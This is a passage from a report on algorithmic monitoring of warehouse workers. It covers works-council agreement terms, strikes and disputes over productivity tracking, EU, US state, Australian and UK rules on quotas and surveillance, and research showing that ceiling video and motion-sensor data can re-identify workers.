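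The sum is small, but the principle matters for activity recognition. If the works council in the invented warehouse agreed to score idle time from second-by-second labels under each picker's name, a picker could still challenge the system. A council that accepts a weak clause in exchange for a pay rise may be giving up protections it has no power to waive. It can still negotiate stricter rules than the GDPR requires.

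German courts had limited such agreements before. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court struck down a conciliation committee's scheme that recorded and evaluated the individual work steps of insurance claims staff throughout the working day. The court considered this a serious intrusion that the employer's interests did not justify. Continuous activity labels look much more like that scheme than like the ten-minute scanner alerts in the French Amazon case. But the Hanover court's 2023 ruling in favour of Amazon shows that German judges do not treat all continuous measurement of work alike.

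### What an agreement should fix

Employers' organisations and unions have already accepted some general principles. In their 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation, the main European federations on both sides agreed that employers should tie data collection to a specific purpose and should not collect data simply because they can. A site agreement has to turn this into terms that someone can check. For the invented warehouse, it could include the following:

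- *Permitted labels.* The system may recognise walking, reaching, lifting and pushing a cart. Any new label, including one that arrives in a software update, needs the council's approval.
- *Smallest reporting group.* Managers see no figure based on fewer than ten pickers.
- *Storage.* The software deletes individual labels at the end of the shift and keeps only totals for each aisle.
- *Discipline.* The employer may not base a warning on sensor data alone, and it must show the picker any record it relies on.
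- *Tests.* Before launch and after every major update, an on-site test must show that the software wrongly labels no more than 2% of any picker's working time as idle. That is nine minutes a shift, so the system would fail if it had a 6% error for even one picker in the test.
- *Audit.* Once a year, an expert chosen by the council checks the access logs, the deletion and the list of active labels, and the employer pays.
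- *Exit.* The agreement expires after 12 months unless both sides renew it. If it expires or a test fails, the employer switches the system off and the supplier deletes the recordings.

The discipline clause has a precedent in the national contract between the Teamsters, a large American union, and the parcel company UPS. That contract restricts dismissals based solely on satellite tracking data, with an exception for dishonesty. The word "solely" leaves room for an employer to add a scanner gap to an idle label and claim to have two pieces of evidence, although both record the same ten minutes. A better clause would require evidence from another kind of source, such as an inspection of the aisle, and oblige the supervisor to ask the picker what happened before anyone drafts a warning.

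A council can use wording from the Parliament's resolution to ask for two other terms without waiting for legislation. The resolution would let workers or their representatives request a review when they have a justified concern that a system is faulty, biased or a threat to health. It would also give the person who oversees the system the authority to override it.

### Strikes and protests over monitoring

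In November 2024, more than 1,500 workers went on strike at warehouses that supply the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. The issues included pay and a productivity framework that compared each worker's speed with a calculated time for the order. The United Workers Union, which represented the workers, said that those who fell short of 100% of the standard risked discipline and that the pace was unsafe. Woolworths said its standards were fair and safe and allowed for individual circumstances. The framework belongs to the same tradition as the engineered standards that Australian grocers adopted in the late 1980s.

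The strike lasted 17 days and left gaps on supermarket shelves. Shortly before it ended, the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, ordered the union to stop blocking access to a site in Melbourne. The union said the settlement ended the automatic link between measured speed and discipline. By the union's account, then, the settlement changed the possible consequences of a low score but left the measurement in place, much as a disciplinary clause in a European works agreement would.

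A dispute at The Warehouse, a New Zealand retailer, is harder to judge because the company and the union disagree about the facts. In November 2026 several hundred distribution centre workers rallied in Auckland and Christchurch. *The Warehouse denies union claims of toilet monitoring at depots* (Tilo, 2026) reports First Union's claim that AI monitoring of toilet breaks had forced workers to relieve themselves in the aisles. Hayley Courtney, a union organiser who had pursued the issue for eight months, said supervisors followed people to the toilet and told them off.

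The company's chief people officer, Richard Parker, said that this "has never happened" and that the company does not track toilet use. He said its scanning devices monitor efficiency, as they have in warehouses for decades, and that the technology is not AI. Tilo cites no document or independent inspection that would settle the matter.

The two sides may disagree partly because they mean different things by monitoring. A company can truthfully say that it does not track toilet visits even though its scanners record a gap during each one. It would help to know whether these gaps lower a worker's efficiency figure and whether supervisors ask about them. If Courtney is right that supervisors follow workers, the harm comes from people and would continue even if the company removed every sensor.

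The protest was also about jobs. Courtney said that stocktaking drones had shrunk the inventory team and asked for redeployment and employment guarantees. Parker replied that no roles had been lost to the drones and that the company had taken on three more temporary workers in the area.

### Monitoring as a tool against organising

Data collected to find slow workers can also show which workers talk to each other. In *Who's Got the Power?*, a 2026 white paper from two advocacy groups, Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji describe how American employers can use workplace technology to identify or isolate people who organise a union. The paper draws partly on press reports. In one reported example, Whole Foods ranked its stores by the likelihood of a union campaign, using more than two dozen measures such as staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from a union office. In another, Amazon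 considered a staff chat app that would block words such as "union" and "grievance".

Neither example involved scanners or motion sensors. Broader evidence comes from surveys of union organisers, who reported electronic surveillance in 14% of US union elections in 1999 and 32% in 2021, though they may have suspected surveillance that they could not prove. The increase suggests that more employers have systems they could use against a union when a campaign begins. It does not show that they installed the systems for that purpose, because electronic monitoring became more common everywhere in those years.

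Employers say they monitor workers to keep them safe, prevent theft, serve customers and measure performance fairly. These reasons are often genuine, but records kept for one purpose can still expose union activity, as managers' notes on strikes did at Passo Corese.

An apparently neutral score can also penalise organising. If a union representative in the invented warehouse spends 20 minutes of her shift advising colleagues, she falls 33 items behind her quota, and the software can flag her even if nobody knows what she said. The agreement should let her book that time under a general code for excused work. It should also forbid searches of individual records during a union election or strike, except to investigate a specific accident or crime.

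### Where the EU proposals stand

The European Parliament adopted its resolution on algorithmic management on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions. It asked the Commission to assess the likely effects and then submit a proposal. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI in the workplace* that members had removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. That left unclear whether they wanted binding rules.

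The annex to the resolution is much more specific. Its rules would cover every worker, including agency workers, and all automated monitoring, whether or not it uses AI. They would therefore cover a simple alert after ten minutes without a scan, which probably falls outside the AI Act. Employers would have to consult representatives on new systems and on updates that directly affect pay, evaluation, task allocation or working time. A person would always have to take disciplinary decisions, and the worker could demand an explanation even if the software had only substantially supported the decision. The annex would also ban using data to predict whether workers will join a union or take collective action. It would not give works councils a veto, so German councils would keep a stronger right under their own law.

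The European Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). In the passage quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, it repeated its general commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, subject to the principle of proportionality, but did not describe the rules it had in mind. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), published in July, was more specific and listed more transparent automated decisions and protection from "excessive monitoring" among five priorities for the planned act. That consultation with employers and unions closed on 28 September.

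Unions and employers want very different things. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) demanded binding legislation on algorithmic management, and industriAll Europe, a federation of manufacturing unions, reports that the confederation wants a separate directive on AI at work. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2026) argued that good jobs result from competitiveness. In *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök asked on behalf of Swedish employers for simpler rules and respect for national bargaining systems.

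Employers have a point about overlap, since a warehouse that uses activity recognition already has to follow the GDPR and will soon have duties under the AI Act. But Aloisi and De Stefano identify a gap in these laws, because a system can satisfy data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets. The invented warehouse could delete every label on time and keep only weekly totals, yet raise its quota from 100 items an hour to 140, which would give pickers less than 26 seconds for each item.

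Unions also have other priorities for the Act. On 1 December 2026, 800 workers from sectors including logistics rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. According to EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions, the three federations behind the rally will judge the Act by its rules on subcontracting and labour agencies. Such rules could matter to warehouse workers, because a temporary worker who fears losing her next assignment is unlikely to challenge a score.

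Finunions' *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026), an article from the Finnish unions' Brussels office, gives 15 December as the expected date for the Commission's proposal. Angene, in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several measures. The Parliament and the member states' governments will have to approve whatever it proposes.

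Platform workers, such as couriers who get their jobs through an app, are further ahead because the Platform Work Directive gives them a right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. The deadline for writing the directive into national law passed on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026), five years after the Commission proposed it. At that pace, warehouse pickers would have comparable rights at the end of 2031. A works council negotiating over sensors now should therefore write the protections it wants into its own agreement.

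## Applying quota, safety and privacy laws outside the European Union

Seven American states have passed laws that regulate quotas and their disclosure, which European data protection law barely addresses. The state laws hardly limit what employers record. California's, the oldest, entitles pickers to a written copy of their quota and, in some circumstances, to 90 days of their own performance figures. New South Wales has gone further by treating pace and monitoring as safety risks, but the main duties in its new law had not taken effect by April 2026.

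### California's quota law, clause by clause

The California Legislature's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), better known as AB 701, took effect on 1 January 2022. It covers employers that control the pay, hours or conditions of at least 100 workers at one warehouse, or 1,000 across the state. Agency workers count towards both thresholds. The invented warehouse has 100 pickers on a single shift, so the law would cover its employer.

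Under Section 2100, a required speed, number of tasks or amount of material within a set time is a quota only if a worker who misses it may suffer an "adverse employment action". The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* lists negative performance reviews, cuts in pay or hours, and dismissal as examples of adverse action. It also explains that a quota need not be a number, and gives the example of a duty to clear every package from a moving conveyor belt.

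Under section 2101, the employer must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to her and of what may happen if she misses it. New workers must receive it when they are hired.

Section 2102 forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including a reasonable time to walk there) or following safety law. An employer may not punish workers for missing a quota that prevents breaks or compliance with safety law, or one the employer never disclosed. This ban on punishment does not mention toilet visits, but the Department's guidance treats a quota that prevents them as unlawful and as one that employers cannot use for discipline.

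Under the guidance, a quota is also unlawful if taking breaks and going to the toilet will make a worker miss it. Suppose the 7.5-hour shift in the invented warehouse includes the two paid ten-minute rest breaks that California requires for a shift of that length, and a picker spends another 12 minutes on toilet visits. She has 418 minutes left. At one item every 36 seconds, she would pick 697 items, 53 short of the quota of 750. To reach 750, she would have to pick almost 108 an hour. The employer could avoid the problem by lowering the quota to 697, or by showing that pickers can comfortably pick 108 items an hour.

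Section 2103 requires any quota or monitoring system to count as productive time the actions a worker takes to comply with safety law. This could help the picker who spent half an hour clearing a collapsed pallet, because a blocked aisle is a hazard, but it would not help someone who spent that time training a colleague.

Under section 2104, a worker who believes that a quota made her miss a break or violate a safety rule can ask for a written description of the quota and her own work-speed data from the past 90 days. The employer has 21 days to answer. The data include time "categorized as performing tasks or not performing tasks", so they cover idle minutes as well as item counts. A former employee can make only one such request.

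**Retaliation and enforcement.** Under section 2105, an employer is presumed to be retaliating if it takes action against a worker within 90 days of her first request in a calendar year, or of a complaint about a quota, unless it proves otherwise. Workers can sue for a court order requiring the employer to comply. When a site's injury rate reaches 1.5 times the warehousing average, state safety or compensation officials must notify the Labor Commissioner, who decides whether to investigate.

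No clause limits which data an employer may collect or how long it may keep them. Section 2104 states that an employer that does not monitor work speed does not have to provide data on it.

### How the other states differ

New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon passed similar laws between 2022 and 2024, and Connecticut and Rhode Island followed in 2026. Rhode Island is the seventh state with such a law, according to its governor's office (*Governor McKee Ceremonially Signs Warehouse Worker Protection Act*, 2026). The Rhode Island law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm.

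| State | In force from | Main difference from California |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 2023 | A quota can also be a standard that sorts a worker's time into working and not working |
| Minnesota | 2023 | Protects prayer breaks, and an injury rate 30% above the industry average triggers an investigation |
| Washington | 2024 | The quota must leave time to walk to the break area and to fetch tools or safety equipment |
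| Oregon | 2025 | Few differences, with the same core of notice, protected breaks and access to data |
| Connecticut | 2026 | Bans targets for less than a working day and standards based only on ranking |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Mainly written notice and protected breaks |

The Senate HELP Committee put Amazon's 2023 injury rate at over 30% above the warehousing average. A site with that rate would have reached Minnesota's injury threshold but might have stayed well below California's, which is 50% above average.

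Connecticut's law is the most relevant to activity recognition. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-1* (2026) extends the definition of a quota to performance standards that measure, record or tally the time during which a worker "is or is not doing a particular activity". A wrist sensor's labels provide much the same information. An employer that used those labels to set a limit on idle minutes would have to disclose the limit in writing.

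The Act also prohibits standards that measure a worker's total output over less than her working day. The invented warehouse could require 750 items a shift but not 100 an hour, so a picker who had a slow morning could catch up in the afternoon. Standards based solely on ranking workers against each other are also unlawful, which would rule out automatic warnings for the slowest 5%. Sarchet, Anthony and colleagues point out in *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* that neither limit appears in the five earlier laws. Because the ranking clause includes the word "solely", an employer could still combine a ranking with a second condition, as Amazon did in its 2020 policy.

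Workers in Connecticut can also request combined figures for similar employees at the same site, and the employer has ten days to answer. California's law does not provide this right. Without those figures, a picker warned for being slower than her colleagues cannot check the comparison. The Act applies only to sites with at least 250 workers, or employers with at least 1,000 in the state, so it would cover the hypothetical warehouse only if other shifts and departments brought the total to 250.

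The same Act requires employers to keep each worker's speed data for three years, whereas in France Amazon could not justify keeping all its indicators for 31 days. Connecticut's rule has a different aim, which is to preserve evidence until a worker or the attorney general needs it. But a company with warehouses in both places cannot use one storage period for all of them, and the American records give managers much more data to search.

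Business groups object strongly to the Act. CBIA's *Bill Makes Connecticut the Worst State for Warehouse Workers* (2026), a US Chamber of Commerce article that Connecticut's main business association republished, predicts that warehouse operators will leave the state. Operators do have a practical problem, since they cannot wait for the daily total when a truck leaves at noon. However, the Act restricts performance standards for individual workers, so on its wording a supervisor could still monitor an aisle's hourly output and send help.

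### Enforcement and results

The best-known case is still California's action against Amazon. On 18 June 2024, the Labor Commissioner's Office fined the company $5,901,700 over its warehouses in Moreno Valley and Redlands, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024). 404 Media reported 46,697 violations at Moreno Valley and 12,320 at Redlands, at $100 each. KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules* reported that nearly 3,000 workers were affected. That is about 20 violations and roughly $2,000 per worker, so the office must have counted the same missing notice repeatedly, perhaps once per pay period.

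Amazon argued that it needed no quota notices because it evaluates workers against their peers. The wording of the California law gives this argument some support, because it refers to a "specified" speed or a "quantified" number of tasks, and a rule about the slowest 5% sets neither. The Commissioner answered that people who must work at a certain speed or face discipline are working under a quota. This reading of the law's purpose is more convincing, because the notice is meant to protect workers who do not know the expected speed. Connecticut avoided the dispute by including ranking in its definition of a quota.

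Amazon appealed, and in June 2024 the case was awaiting a hearing. A decision on whether peer comparison is a quota would matter more to other employers than the fine, so it is worth checking the outcome with the Commissioner's office before citing the fine. The citations were part of a campaign in which the office contacted more than 1,000 employers and let those that were breaking the law correct their practices. According to KQED, Commissioner Lilia García-Brower said that Amazon had "declined to engage".

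A written quota does not change how managers behave on the warehouse floor. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Veronica Kern, who had worked for Amazon for seven years and sorted products at Moreno Valley, said managers publicly reprimanded people they considered too slow. A public reprimand probably falls short of an adverse employment action, so AB 701 would not prevent it even if every worker had the quota in writing.

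In New York, large warehouse employers now face a safety law as well as the quota law. Since June 2025, the safety law has required them to assess and reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries. In October 2026, a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state's labour department to investigate Amazon (Teamsters, *COALITION DEMANDS NEW YORK DEPARTMENT OF LABOR INVESTIGATE AMAZON SAFETY VIOLATIONS*, 2026). Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that union members have won a state investigation into their warehouse, though an investigation is not a finding against the company.

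It is difficult to tell whether the quota laws have made work slower or safer. AB 701 required the Commissioner to report by January 2023 on complaints, investigations and quotas at warehouses with high injury rates. By then the law had been in force for only a year, too short a time to show much about injuries. A fall in California's injury rate since 2022 would not show that the law made work safer, because injuries have fallen across the country.

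A better study would compare large warehouses in California with similar ones in states without a quota law, before and after 2022. Whole states have enough workers for this comparison, unlike the single site in the earlier calculation. Researchers would also need the actual quotas, since an employer can comply with the notice rule by writing down the same quota it used before.

### What American privacy law adds

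California's general privacy law has covered employees since 2023, which is unusual among the states. Workers at businesses above a certain size can ask to see, correct or delete their personal information, subject to exceptions. Employers must tell workers what they collect and why, and must keep collection proportionate to that purpose. These rules resemble the GDPR's, but workers normally cannot sue over a breach and depend on the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act.

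The agency adopted rules on automated decisions in July 2025. They apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decisions about matters such as hiring, pay, work assignments, promotion, suspension or dismissal. From 1 January 2027, the business must give notice beforehand, explain how the technology works when asked, and in many cases let people opt out or appeal to a person.

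An employer can avoid these duties through human involvement, which requires the person deciding to understand the output, review it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The personnel officer in the invented warehouse who signs dismissal letters in under a minute would almost certainly not meet these requirements. But a warning is not on the list of decisions these rules cover, so a picker may have no rights under them until the warnings lead to suspension or dismissal.

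The same package also requires businesses to write a risk assessment before they use automated processing to infer a worker's performance, behaviour or movements from systematic observation. This requirement is less noticed but matters more for wrist sensors. An employer that labels every second of a picker's shift would struggle to argue that it does not apply. Businesses already using such systems have until the end of 2027 to write the assessment.

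Illinois regulates a narrower set of data but gives workers a stronger remedy. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting this data, a company must explain the collection in writing and obtain a signed release. Workers can sue without proving harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless one.

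Warehouses and logistics companies have faced such claims mainly over time clocks and headsets. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers* (2023), a case about a logistics company's fingerprint time clock, the Illinois Supreme Court held that workers have five years to sue. Also in 2023, Whole Foods agreed to pay about $300,000 to settle claims that headset software at a distribution centre had collected workers' voiceprints without the required consent.

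The legislature reduced the potential damages in August 2024 by limiting each worker to one award for repeated scans by the same method. If 100 pickers in the invented warehouse clocked in and out by fingerprint for 22 shifts, they would produce 4,400 scans. At $1,000 per award, the theoretical damages would be $4.4 million under the old rule and $100,000 under the new one. Wrist movements are not on the Illinois list, so the Act probably does not cover activity labels from an inertial sensor, though it would cover software that matched pickers' faces to paths on video.

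Federal law adds little protection. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of communications, which do not include scans of items. The National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to spy on union activity, but in February 2025 the labour board's acting general counsel withdrew a 2022 memo that had argued for broader limits on electronic monitoring. Organisations interviewed by GAO linked productivity monitoring to injuries, but no federal safety standard limits the pace of warehouse work. Inspectors have to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free from serious recognised hazards.

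### Bills that passed, failed or met a veto

Congress has not passed a federal version of the state quota laws. A similar bill, S. 2613, was introduced on 31 July 2025 and remains with a Senate committee, according to JD Supra's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws*. Unless it passes first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, lists penalties in the proposed federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act that range from $10,000 per violation to $769,870 for each repeated or wilful one. The top figure is more than 250 times Connecticut's maximum of $3,000, although Sarchet and colleagues note that Connecticut's law does not specify whether its penalties apply per worker.

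Connecticut shows that a quota bill's passage can depend heavily on the legislation it is packaged with. Three quota bills failed there in 2025. The 2026 version passed as part of an emergency package that also dealt with schools, elections and pensions, and the governor signed it on 3 March.

*2026 Acts Affecting Business and Jobs* (Leser, 2026) summarises two other relevant laws that the state passed in 2026. Both took effect on 1 October, and neither bans any form of monitoring. The first requires employers that monitor staff electronically to give notice of the locations they may monitor and to post the notice there. They need not name the locations if they have reasonable grounds to monitor for security and employee safety, an exception that many warehouses could probably use for their cameras. The second requires businesses to give workers written notice when they use automated technology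 in employment decisions. The notice must include the types and sources of data that the technology analyses.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that its notice requirements were too broad and would have applied even to harmless tools, and he pointed to the state privacy agency's new rules. Those rules are at best a partial substitute, because they require notice, access and sometimes an appeal but do not forbid dismissals decided by software alone.

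### New South Wales treats the system as a safety risk

Australian regulators increasingly address these tools through work safety law. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, said in guidance published in July 2026 that new digital technologies may create or change safety risks, as Food Processing reported in *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. New South Wales has gone further by amending its work safety statute.

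According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a "digital work system" means an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or an online platform, so the law covers a simple ten-minute alert as well as a neural network. Businesses must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that such systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk.

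A second duty, in the new section 21A, requires the business to consider whether systems that allocate work lead to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive monitoring or unlawful discrimination. Holding Redlich, an Australian law firm, adds that the business remains responsible even if an algorithm further up the chain assigned the work. A warehouse could not excuse an unsafe pace by blaming its software supplier or the retailer whose orders it fills.

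This approach also covers the pace of work. If the invented warehouse raised its quota to 140 items an hour, a Californian employer could comply by announcing the new quota, provided workers could still take their breaks and work safely. In New South Wales, the employer would have to consider whether the new pace was excessive. The productivity framework behind the 2024 Woolworths strike could clearly be assessed in the same way.

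The terms "excessive" and "unreasonable" are weak because they set no numerical limit. Evidence on pace and injuries is contested, as the dispute over Amazon's own analyses shows, and an employer can argue that a slower pace is not reasonably practicable. The outcome will depend largely on whether inspectors and unions can examine the system itself.

The power of inspection may therefore be the most useful part. Union officials with a safety entry permit will be able to require reasonable help to access and inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach of the safety law. They must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice and follow the regulator's guidelines. Those guidelines will need to address employers' reasonable concerns about trade secrets and other workers' personal data.

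The Act received assent on 18 February 2026, but in April only the provisions on preparing the guidelines were in force. The main duties start on a date the government proclaims, and the inspection power can start no earlier than one month after the first guidelines are published. An assessor should check whether either is in force before relying on it. The state's older Workplace Surveillance Act already requires employers to give 14 days' written notice before they start monitoring staff by camera, computer or tracking device.

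### The UK keeps the European method

The UK retained the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so the five questions applied to Amazon's indicators largely carry over. In guidance published in October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection authority, tells employers who monitor workers to choose the least intrusive means of achieving their purpose, explain the monitoring to workers, and complete an impact assessment where the risk is high. It also advises them to seek the views of workers or their representatives. In research published with the guidance, 70% of people said they would consider monitoring by an employer intrusive.

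The guidance sets no fixed limit on scans or idle minutes in warehouses, but the ICO has acted on excessive collection. In February 2024 it ordered the leisure company Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The company had not shown why less intrusive methods, such as cards or fobs, would not work, or offered staff a clear alternative. Under Illinois law, the case would instead have depended on whether each worker had signed a release, a test that gives less protection to a picker who feels unable to refuse.

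The UK has moved away from the EU's approach to automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant decisions to be made without human involvement in more cases, provided that workers are told about the decision and can contest it and obtain human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health data, still face stricter limits. A British employer that let software issue warnings based on ordinary scan counts would therefore face fewer obstacles than a French one, but it would still have to justify the counts themselves.

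### A warning for low output in California

Suppose the invented warehouse is in California, and the picker who cleared the collapsed pallet receives a written warning for picking 700 items instead of 750. She should first ask for the written description of her quota. If her employer never gave her one, it could not lawfully punish her for missing the quota. A warning that counts towards dismissal probably qualifies as punishment.

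She can then ask for 90 days of her own speed data, but only if she believes that the quota made her miss a break or violate a safety rule, and a warning alone is not enough. She might say that reaching 750 items would have meant leaving the pallet in the aisle. At 22 shifts a month, the data would cover about 66 shifts and, at her quota, 49,500 scans. She should also ask for the daily totals and the list of gaps, since the raw scans would be hard to use.

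She has two other routes in California. Under the labour code, she can ask to see the personnel records on her performance, which the employer must provide within 30 days. An employer that fails to do so faces a $750 penalty, according to the Department of Industrial Relations. Under the state's privacy law, she can also request sensor readings and camera paths linked to her, and the employer usually has 45 days to respond. She can make this request whether or not she has missed a break, and it covers wrist data that the employer uses only to redesign the aisles.

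She can use these records to argue that the half hour was safety work and therefore productive time. If the employer leaves those 30 minutes out of the calculation, there is no longer a reason for the warning. AB 701 does not give her a right to her colleagues' figures or to the error rate of the activity recognition software, although both could matter if the warning is based on a ranking or on idle labels.

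The employer could still record nearly everything. It may log each scan and gap under the worker's name, label her movements every second and film the aisles, as long as it gives the required notices, completes the risk assessment and can defend the collection as proportionate. California bans recording in toilets and changing rooms, but has no rule like the French one that stopped Amazon from keeping every indicator for a month. If the employer stopped attaching consequences to individual output, its targets would no longer be quotas and AB 701 would not apply to them, even if it kept using the wrist sensors.

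## Measuring the work without identifying the worker

An employer can learn a great deal about a warehouse without knowing who did what. Removing names is rarely enough to protect workers' identities, because other records and the workers' movements can still identify them. In one Japanese warehouse, software matched ceiling video to workers' phones and identified them correctly for 97% of the time it tracked them. The safest designs combine many workers' data before storing it. The combined data can be used to study aisles and shelves, but not to coach or appraise individuals.

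### How CorVS+ identifies people on ceiling video

Ceiling cameras seldom show faces, so a supplier might describe their video as anonymous. CorVS+, the method that Kano and colleagues developed for warehouses, is a good test of that claim because it ignores appearance altogether. It works in five steps:

1. Software finds each person in the video and joins their positions on the floor into a track. It calculates the person's speed and turning rate from the track.
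2. A phone worn on the lower back records the worker's acceleration and rotation, under an ID the worker has entered.
3. A neural network compares up to a minute of each track with the same minute from each phone. It estimates the probability that both belong to the same person.
4. A separate formula rates the reliability of each estimate. The rating is low when both the track and the phone are almost still, since one motionless person is much like another.
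5. The software ignores the least reliable estimates and averages the rest. It assigns a track to a phone if that phone alone averages above 90%, and rules out any phone below 10%. If it rules out every phone, it treats the person as someone without one. Otherwise it leaves the track open.

Kano and colleagues tested the method in the receiving area of a working warehouse, where 29 workers carried phones. The tool distributor Trusco Nakayama provided the site and helped fund the research. The dataset covers a single busy hour, which produced 38 km of tracks and, summed across all the phones, 27 hours of sensor readings. The researchers used the first half hour for training and the second for testing.

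In the test, the software correctly identified 70 of the 96 tracks left by workers with phones, misidentified three and left 23 unidentified. Most of the failures were short tracks, so the software still identified these workers correctly for 97% of the time that the cameras tracked them. If it did as well in the invented warehouse and the cameras never lost sight of a picker, it would follow her by name for about seven and a quarter hours of her 7.5-hour shift.

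The method also attached a worker's identity to 15 tracks of people who carried no phone, a mistake that could matter to an individual. In a warehouse, people without phones can include visiting truck drivers. These 15 tracks made up 17% of all the tracks the method assigned to a worker, though again they were mostly short.

The results would probably be worse in everyday use. The researchers corrected the tracks by hand before the test, and at least 24 of the 25 workers filmed in the second half hour had also appeared in the first.

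### Is this less intrusive than face recognition?

Kano and colleagues argue that their method raises fewer privacy concerns than face recognition because it needs no database of profiles. Their argument is reasonable, since a stolen face template remains useful for years, while an employer can replace a phone log-in in a minute. A worker can also put the phone down at the end of the shift, after which the cameras can no longer identify her.

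During the shift, however, the difference is small. Pickers cannot put down the handheld terminals they work with, and the list that links log-ins to employees serves the same purpose as the profile database. As with face recognition, the result is a record of a named worker's path through the building. The method is more intrusive in one respect, because it works from overhead angles at which workers could reasonably assume that nobody can recognise them. Kano and colleagues suggest combining the identified locations with the warehouse's operational logs to identify packages on the video. The combined record would also describe the worker in more detail.

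Identifying a picker in the invented warehouse might not require the neural network. Anyone with both the scan log and the camera tracks could check which tracks were at a storage location when a named picker scanned an item there. Two or three such matches would usually single out one track. An assessor should therefore ask whether the video contains names, which other records exist, and who could compare those records with the video.

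### Recognising people by how they move

Sensor data can identify people even without a second record. In *Multi-Channel Time-Series Person and Soft-Biometric Identification*, Nair, Moya Rueda and colleagues (2023) used recordings from LARa, the Dortmund dataset of picking and packing, to train a network to identify from one second of data which of eight people was moving. It was right 94% of the time with five sensors and 93% with three MotionMiners sensors worn on the hip and wrists, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With five sensors, people were easiest to identify when they pushed a cart (93%) and hardest when they handled things low down (67%).

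The network was trained on labelled recordings of all eight people, so it could identify them but no one else. Some of its success may also have come from how a particular sensor sat on a particular arm, which a network can learn when the recordings of each person vary too little. Nair and colleagues therefore call for future datasets with more varied recordings of each person.

Results from real workplaces were much weaker. With data on six people in two warehouses, the network was right at most 57% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. This fits the view of Kano and colleagues that the movements a task requires often mask a person's own way of walking. But each identification used only one second of data. An analyst with an hour of readings could choose the name that came up most often, which would fail only if the network regularly mistook one person for another.

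Nair and colleagues also tried to infer sex, age, weight and height from the movements of people whose data the network had not been trained on. When each trait had two possible values, accuracy ranged from 35% to 65%, roughly what tossing a coin would achieve. Eight people are too few to show that such inferences are impossible, but these results do not support claims by suppliers or critics that wrist data reveal a stranger's age.

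A newer and much larger experiment, *MultiGait* (Todt, Dissert and colleagues, 2026), tested sensors that suppliers often present as better for privacy than video. The researchers recorded 199 people walking through a laboratory with eight kinds of sensor, including depth and thermal cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and wifi signals. For every kind except radar, at least one recognition program matched over 99% of the walks to the right person, and for radar the best result exceeded 80%. The programs did not need faces or clothing, because the researchers had reduced the camera images to silhouettes.

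As in the LARa experiment, the training and test data came from the same recording session. The programs did poorly when the researchers instead tested them on a session recorded months apart from the training data. The participants were also mostly students, with an average age of 23, and they walked up and down instead of picking. The experiment is strong evidence that software can identify a worker from a silhouette within a shift, but much weaker evidence that it could recognise the same picker months later.

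### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in EU law

Data are pseudonymous if nobody can link them to a person without additional information, such as a list of codes, which the employer keeps separately and protects. They remain personal data for anyone who can use that list. Data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. If the invented warehouse replaces Ana's name with "picker 47" and the personnel department keeps the list, her records are pseudonymous, and the employer still has to justify them.

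The law used to be less clear about outside companies that receive only the codes. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called *EDPS v SRB*, addressed this. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular after the Spanish bank collapsed in 2017. It replaced their names with random codes and passed comments to a consultancy. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, only the SRB could link the codes back to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people about the consultancy.

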